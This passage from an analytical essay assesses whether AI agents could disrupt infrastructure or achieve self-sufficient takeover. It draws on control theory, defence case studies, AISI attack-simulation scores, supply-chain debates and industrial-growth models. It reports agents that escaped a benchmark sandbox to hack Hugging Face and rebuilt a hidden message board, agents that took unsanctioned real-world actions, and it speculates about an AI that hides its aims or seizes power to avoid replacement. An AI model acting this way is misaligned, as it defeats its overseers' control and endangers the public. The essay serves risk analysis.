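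All of these controllers had plenty of sensors and a direct connection to the equipment because the owners provided them. An agent trying to steer a society would have far less information and control. Central banks use feedback to steer an economy, with good data and the legal power to set interest rates. But economic figures arrive weeks late, statisticians revise them, and a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect. US inflation still reached about 9 per cent in 2022, against a target of 2 per cent. An AI agent might read the data better than central bankers do, but it would face the same delays without the bank's powers.

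### Why disruption takes less

Disrupting a system can require much less than steering it. In the worked example, repeated corrections keep the error near 5 mm. If somebody stops the corrections, the error passes 3 m after four steps. They don't need to know which way the object will go or control it afterwards.

This applies only to systems that become unstable without control. Others stop, as a tokamak does. When control of its plasma is lost, the walls may be damaged, but the plasma disappears within a fraction of a second and the reaction can't spread. Most infrastructure is between these two cases, because it can fail badly but has protections that stop many failures from spreading.

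The US stock market failed this way in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official investigation, an investment fund used a simple program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs traded the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The program had no model of the market, and nobody intended the crash. But the fund sold billions of dollars of contracts, so an agent without capital could not have made the same trade.

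Disruption can also take very little effort. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. The update disrupted airline schedules without anyone having to forecast them. It did so much damage because customers had already given CrowdStrike deep access to their machines. An outside agent would have to obtain that access first.

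Precise physical damage is harder to cause than general disruption. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of one plant and reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Iran then replaced the machines. Disrupting a complex system is still easier than steering one, but this helps an attacker who would accept almost any kind of breakdown much more than one who needs specific equipment to fail and stay broken.

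### How well the defences of infrastructure work

When hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, power company staff drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand. The blackout lasted no more than about six hours, but some of the control systems the hackers damaged were still not fully working two months later. Manual fallback shortened the blackout but did not prevent the harm. It also depends on having enough people who know how to run the equipment, and a company may lose them if it automates for long enough.

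Fail-safes are designed to put equipment into a harmless state when something goes wrong. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers that are meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The fail-safe worked, but the hackers had already got through the isolation around the plant's last automatic line of defence. A shutdown is also disruptive in itself. In 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline. The criminals apparently never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company closed the pipeline for five days, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol.

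Redundancy means having spare capacity or duplicate parts. Grid operators generally plan for the loss of any single large component, and can sometimes cope with losing more. In 2013, gunmen in California disabled 17 large transformers at one substation, and the power company avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity. In 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some for four days. The North Carolina attackers didn't need to understand the grid better than the California gunmen did, because they shot at a part of it with less spare capacity.

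Duplicate parts help much less if they share a weakness. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of disabling each of three independent backups, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling all three. If all three run the same faulty software, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. An AI agent that is good at finding software flaws would gain most where operators have bought identical equipment, so using different kinds of backup may protect a system better than adding more of the same kind.

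Financial markets rely on pauses in trading to limit crashes. The Flash Crash ended soon after a futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares that move too far too quickly, and tightened the older rules for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

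Trading pauses work well when buyers temporarily disappear, because they break the loop between falling prices and automatic selling. They do nothing about a real loss of value, and they can have side effects. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within days because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped.

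These defences rarely prevent disruption, but they mostly make it shorter and more local. That makes them very good protection against a takeover, which would require many systems to stay broken or under the agent's control while people repair them. A short, local disruption can still cause serious harm, for example if a hospital loses power for six hours.

### How far AI agents get in simulated attacks

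Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI has built two simulated networks for AI agents to attack. The first is an office network with about 20 machines. Gaining control of it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second contains industrial equipment, and the attack on it is shorter. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

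AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to take over the office network. It failed on the industrial network, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure is not evidence that industrial equipment itself is difficult for AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version succeeded on both. The most recent figures for the office network come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

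| Model | Office network | Industrial equipment | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | No success | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Two best closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | Not given | July–August 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Not given | July–August 2026 |

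With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The evidence of rapid improvement is stronger, because the best model before Mythos Preview completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more than the higher scores, because its developer planned to release the weights and its safeguards didn't stop it from attacking in the tests. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the price of its successor, K3.1 Pro, an attempt would cost at most about $1,000, or $10,000 per success. The agent in the earlier examples could save that in five months from its surplus of $2,000 a month. A lack of capital is therefore a weak obstacle to this kind of attack.

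Neither simulated network had staff or software trying to stop the intruder, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut the agent out, even an agent that made no technical mistakes would finish only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). AISI said in April that it would build defended networks, but by late November it had not announced any results from them on its blog.

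Experiments with AI defenders suggest that network design matters a great deal. In one series, AI attackers compromised part of a simulated company network in all ten attempts. On a simulated military network, the defenders won or forced a stalemate all ten times.

Another test used real software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category and had no success against fully hardened targets. Its score for avoiding detection was 52 per cent, barely above Sol's 51 per cent. That is encouraging for defenders who rely on catching intruders, though it's only one company's test.

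OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sounds more worrying. It classes the model's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Both assessments can be right, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, though much of the world's infrastructure is neither.

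### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Without anyone telling them to, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

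The agents were good at recovering from setbacks. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that they had turned part of OpenAI's systems into a message board, where they shared credentials and strategies. OpenAI staff accidentally wiped it while dealing with a server outage, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. They only had to notice that something had stopped working and try alternatives, without needing to predict the outage. This ability makes an attack harder to stop by removing one tool at a time.

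The intrusion is strong evidence that agents can reach other people's computers without money of their own. They didn't have to buy access, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. But they used a great deal of OpenAI's capital. If all 700 agents had run continuously for six days at the earlier price of $2,800 a month each, the bill would have been almost $390,000. This is only a rough indication, because we don't know how long each agent ran or what it cost OpenAI to run its models. An unowned agent might have managed with far fewer copies, but it could not have wasted computing so freely.

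The damage was small compared with the scale of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and data. A passage in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the test. An employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

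Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had defenders, who detected the intrusion and responded with the help of AI. The agents still got in, which weakens the hope that active defence would keep such agents out, although it evidently helped to remove them. We can learn very little about physical effects from the incident, because Hugging Face doesn't run pumps or power lines and the agents were looking for information. We can't infer from their success whether they could have crossed from an office network into industrial equipment, or damaged it once there.

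In a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 such instances across 122 attempts at its challenges. None of these actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no real harm.

In January 2026, an unknown person used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. This is the clearest public case of an AI-assisted intruder approaching industrial equipment. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, says the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. Claude recognised that one server was a gateway to the utility's equipment and identified it as a valuable target. The attempts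 to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

This case counts against the idea that the need for specialised knowledge protects infrastructure, since the AI supplied enough of it to find the gateway within hours. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened next, because after getting past the login the intruder would still have had to understand the plant, get past its fail-safes and cause damage faster than staff could respond. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models don't give them new ways to attack industrial equipment. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to play down the threat.

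A login can stop an outsider, but not an agent that a utility has already authorised to run its pumps. That agent would be able to read the sensors, operate the equipment and respond quickly enough for feedback control. Protection would then depend on limits that the agent can't change and on staff who can still run the plant by hand.

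## Whether AI could replace the human industry it depends on

Staff who can run a plant by hand protect the public from an AI agent, but the agent also depends on them. If they all died or stopped work, the electricity would fail and the agent's computers would stop. An AI that got rid of humanity would therefore have to run the mines, factories and power stations that keep it working. This is the objection that AI lacks capital, applied on the largest scale.

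Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing without human labour. In a January 2026 post, she proposed testing this by asking whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI might fail this test even if it had the necessary skills. For example, an AI that knew how to run a power station but had no robots there might lose its electricity before it could build any.

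### From the quartz mine to the data centre

Self-sufficient AI would have to run and repair all the industry that makes and powers its computers. Refiners extract silicon from quartz. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs. A chip factory uses light to print circuits on each disc, layer by layer. Other plants package the chips and build them into servers. The servers need cooling, as well as electricity supplied through power stations, transformers and cables. The AI would also need factories for its robots, and suppliers of steel, chemicals and machine tools.

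Chip-making is the part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Much of the purest quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina. According to AI Impacts, much of the knowledge at each step is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

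AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, partly because a GPU lasts only five to seven years. That deadline is softer than it sounds. If chips fail at random and last six years on average, the share still working after t years is

e^(−t/6)

or about 19 per cent after ten years. An AI that could manage with 1 per cent of today's chips would have about 28 years to learn to make new ones. This is optimistic, because chips of the same age tend to wear out together. The electricity would also fail much sooner, unless robots could already maintain a power supply. But an AI might survive for a long time on a small scale without a chip factory. AI Impacts' more cautious claim holds up better: an AI that had never tested these skills would be gambling its whole future on them, and people would probably notice if it practised making chips or running its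 own grid.

### How long new plants take

Critics of takeover scenarios argue that new technology requires more than intelligence, and they point to the time and money that large projects take. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

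Suppose that a project needs a years of thought and b years of building and testing, one after the other. An AI that thinks s times as fast as people would finish it in

a/s + b

years. If thought took up five of a project's fifteen years, thinking a hundred times faster would still leave just over ten. The critics are right about this as long as b stays the same, but better designs might need fewer tests. The F-35 is also an unusually slow example, since it had to come in three versions and satisfy several countries.

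An AI whose only goal was to keep itself running could copy existing factories, which is much faster than inventing something new. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Chip factories are harder to copy. TSMC took more than three years to get its first factory in Arizona into volume production, although it had built many others and could send experienced staff from Taiwan.

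### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate for the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years below 10 per cent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

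Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He expects humanoid robots to spread slowly too, with 10 to 20 years between a prototype that can do everything a person can and the 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots that would replace human workers.

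Current robots lack good hands, in Lee's view, and they also break too often. The importance of repairs is easy to show. Suppose a robot works for h hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, including the labour needed to make the parts. The robots have

h − r

hours left for other work per breakdown. If a robot runs for 100 hours and a repair takes 20, a fifth of all robot labour goes on repairs. If a repair takes 120 hours, the robots can't even maintain themselves, however many of them there are. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals without a factory.

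Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI would make many existing robots useful. Manufacturers are already increasing robot production. She also expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip-making, because TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand from AI companies. Lee doubts that automating chip factories further would help much. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that the factories are short of people who know what to do when something goes wrong.

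Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge involved is tacit. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first point is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, where automating a few specialists would save little money. For these suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs, which do not yet exist.

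Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. That work is spread all over the world, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile, for example, when a machine gets stuck. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might get by with people it had bribed or coerced. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, even if AI gave all the orders.

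### Factories that build factories

The case for a short timescale depends partly on how fast automated industry could grow. Today, a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. If robots and AI did all the work, an economy could manufacture its own workers and put far more of its output into expansion.

Suppose that each $1 million of machinery produces enough to add r million dollars' worth of new machinery a year, after replacing what wears out, and that people allow a share s of this to go into expansion. The stock of machinery then grows at a rate of rs a year and doubles in

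ln 2 / (r × s)

years. If r is 0.7 and all of it goes into expansion, the doubling time is about one year. If half of it does, the doubling time is about two years.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates this growth rate from US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. His longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one by one, so each row in the table below includes the obstacles above it. The figures are for factories that run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance.

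| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer mines and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Human consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

By comparison, the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. Binder cites several other estimates close to his own, including *The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought in 2025. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even without automated research. But the estimates Binder cites all assume full automation, so their agreement doesn't make that assumption more likely.

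### Materials, energy and construction

Metals are a minor obstacle. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on the total. Oil matters more, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 11 to about 18 months, excluding construction delays and consumption. This estimate assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar power is probably longer.

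Energy sets another limit, because making a solar panel takes energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures this by energy payback time (P), which is how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. If all the energy from panels goes into making more panels, their number doubles in about 0.69 × P. For real panels, P is very roughly a year, so their number could double in about eight months if they powered nothing else. If only a quarter of the energy went into new panels, doubling would take almost three years.

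Slow construction would also delay growth. If new buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time would rise from 11 to about 17 months, even if equipment arrived without delay. None of these limits would stop the growth, but together they could make the doubling time considerably longer than Binder's headline figure of about a year.

The start would be slower still, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation, and another two years to double again.

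Chips are a more serious gap in the calculation. One reader argued that scaling up advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail and that figures for a larger sector could hide a problem. For example, an industry-wide average doesn't show that only one Dutch company can make a machine needed for advanced chips. Binder also treats the US economy as closed, which in effect assumes that American factories could produce everything the country now imports.

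The greatest uncertainty is whether full automation will happen. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder replies to part of this objection by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But workers would have to move to wherever the remaining tasks are, and Lee's example of the Chilean mine suggests this would be difficult.

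Even if Binder is right, such an economy would not be self-sufficient. It could produce twenty times as much as today's economy and still stop if its human workers stopped working. The 99 per cent automation Lee describes is therefore compatible with very fast growth, so rapid growth alone would not show that AI no longer needed people.

Robot production gives a better idea of when AI could replace human industry. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand, Denain and Rivière find it plausible that factories would be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The main constraint is the supply of precision gears for the joints.

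Suppose factories made 10 million robots in the first year after robots became good enough, and doubled production every year after that. They would have made 150 million after four years and more than a billion after seven. Making enough robots would therefore take seven to ten years, which is at or just below the lower end of Lee's estimate. For Cotra to be right about the mid-2030s, capable and durable robots would have to arrive within the next few years, or AI would have to manage with far fewer robots than Lee thinks it needs or find a different technology.

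### A shortcut through new technology

Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These could replace much of the supply chain, so the difficulty of building a chip factory would matter much less. She has also written that near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology would probably follow within a year or two of AI surpassing human researchers.

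*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, separates this claim into two steps. The first is that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second, that this AI would then develop radical physical technology, has had much less attention. It assumes that a shortage of skilled researchers is the main obstacle to such technology, and hardly anyone has worked out how difficult any particular device would be to build.

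Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating the time and resources required. Similar work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they worked. This example also gives some reason to doubt that the delay would be short, since decades of engineering were still needed after the calculation.

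Such a study could help even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, smarter ones still might, because they might find a method the others had missed. Until somebody does such a study, the microscopic route justifies wider uncertainty about the date, but not a confident forecast of ten years.

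### Harms that don't require self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency matters most if an AI is to survive the end of humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that to cause extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without human support. The last is necessary because some people would survive the initial disaster, and the AI would have to continue after society collapsed.

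Vermeer's team deliberately studied only extinction. A nuclear war that killed most people but not all would therefore count as a failure for the AI, although it would be one of the worst events in history. An attacker doesn't need to replace any industry to commit fraud, cause blackouts or carry out terrorist attacks.

An AI doesn't need to outlast an attack if a person is using it as a weapon, or if it is an agent indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts compares such an agent to someone who commits murder and then suicide, and accepts that its argument would not apply. An agent could also be indifferent without being suicidal. If it only wanted a high score on a test that ended tomorrow, the state of the power grid next year wouldn't affect its plans. AI Impacts replies that an agent without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. That makes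 extinction less likely, but offers little reassurance about smaller harms.

An AI could also take power without killing the workers it depends on. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, argues this in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01 per cent of the country's population. This shows that a conqueror can gain control of an industrial country while leaving nearly all its workers alive. But the small percentage understates the difficulty, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities, and an AI would need a comparable threat.

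A ruler who needs workers is still vulnerable to them. When Dutch railway staff went on strike in September 1944, the Germans had to bring in their own people to run trains. They also blocked food shipments in retaliation, which contributed to a famine. If an AI government depended on people, we would have some power over it, but using that power could do us great harm. Binder worries that human rulers would escape this dependence too. A government with automated factories and weapons would need far fewer taxpayers and soldiers, and could ignore its citizens long before AI was fully self-sufficient.

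### Whether an AI could wait

An AI that wanted to outlast humanity might not have to build the industry it needs itself. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, because automation would be faster and cheaper. Binder thinks governments would struggle to stop this, since any country that allowed it would become much richer. The AI could behave well while people built robots, power stations and automated chip factories for their own reasons. It would not need to buy anything in secret, and practising how to run the supply chain would look like ordinary work.

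This is a strong reply to the claim that the size of the supply chain makes a takeover impossible, because it implies that the supply chain would mostly delay a takeover rather than prevent it. But waiting is risky for the AI. Companies replace their models often, and a model retired next year gains nothing from a factory that opens in ten years unless its successors share its goals. People can also use the time to get better at detecting hidden aims. Even if the risk of discovery were only 1 per cent each month, an AI would have about a 30 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for ten years.

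An AI might also act early if waiting seemed dangerous. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, it might try to seize power while it still depended on millions of people, even though people would then have the best chance of stopping it.
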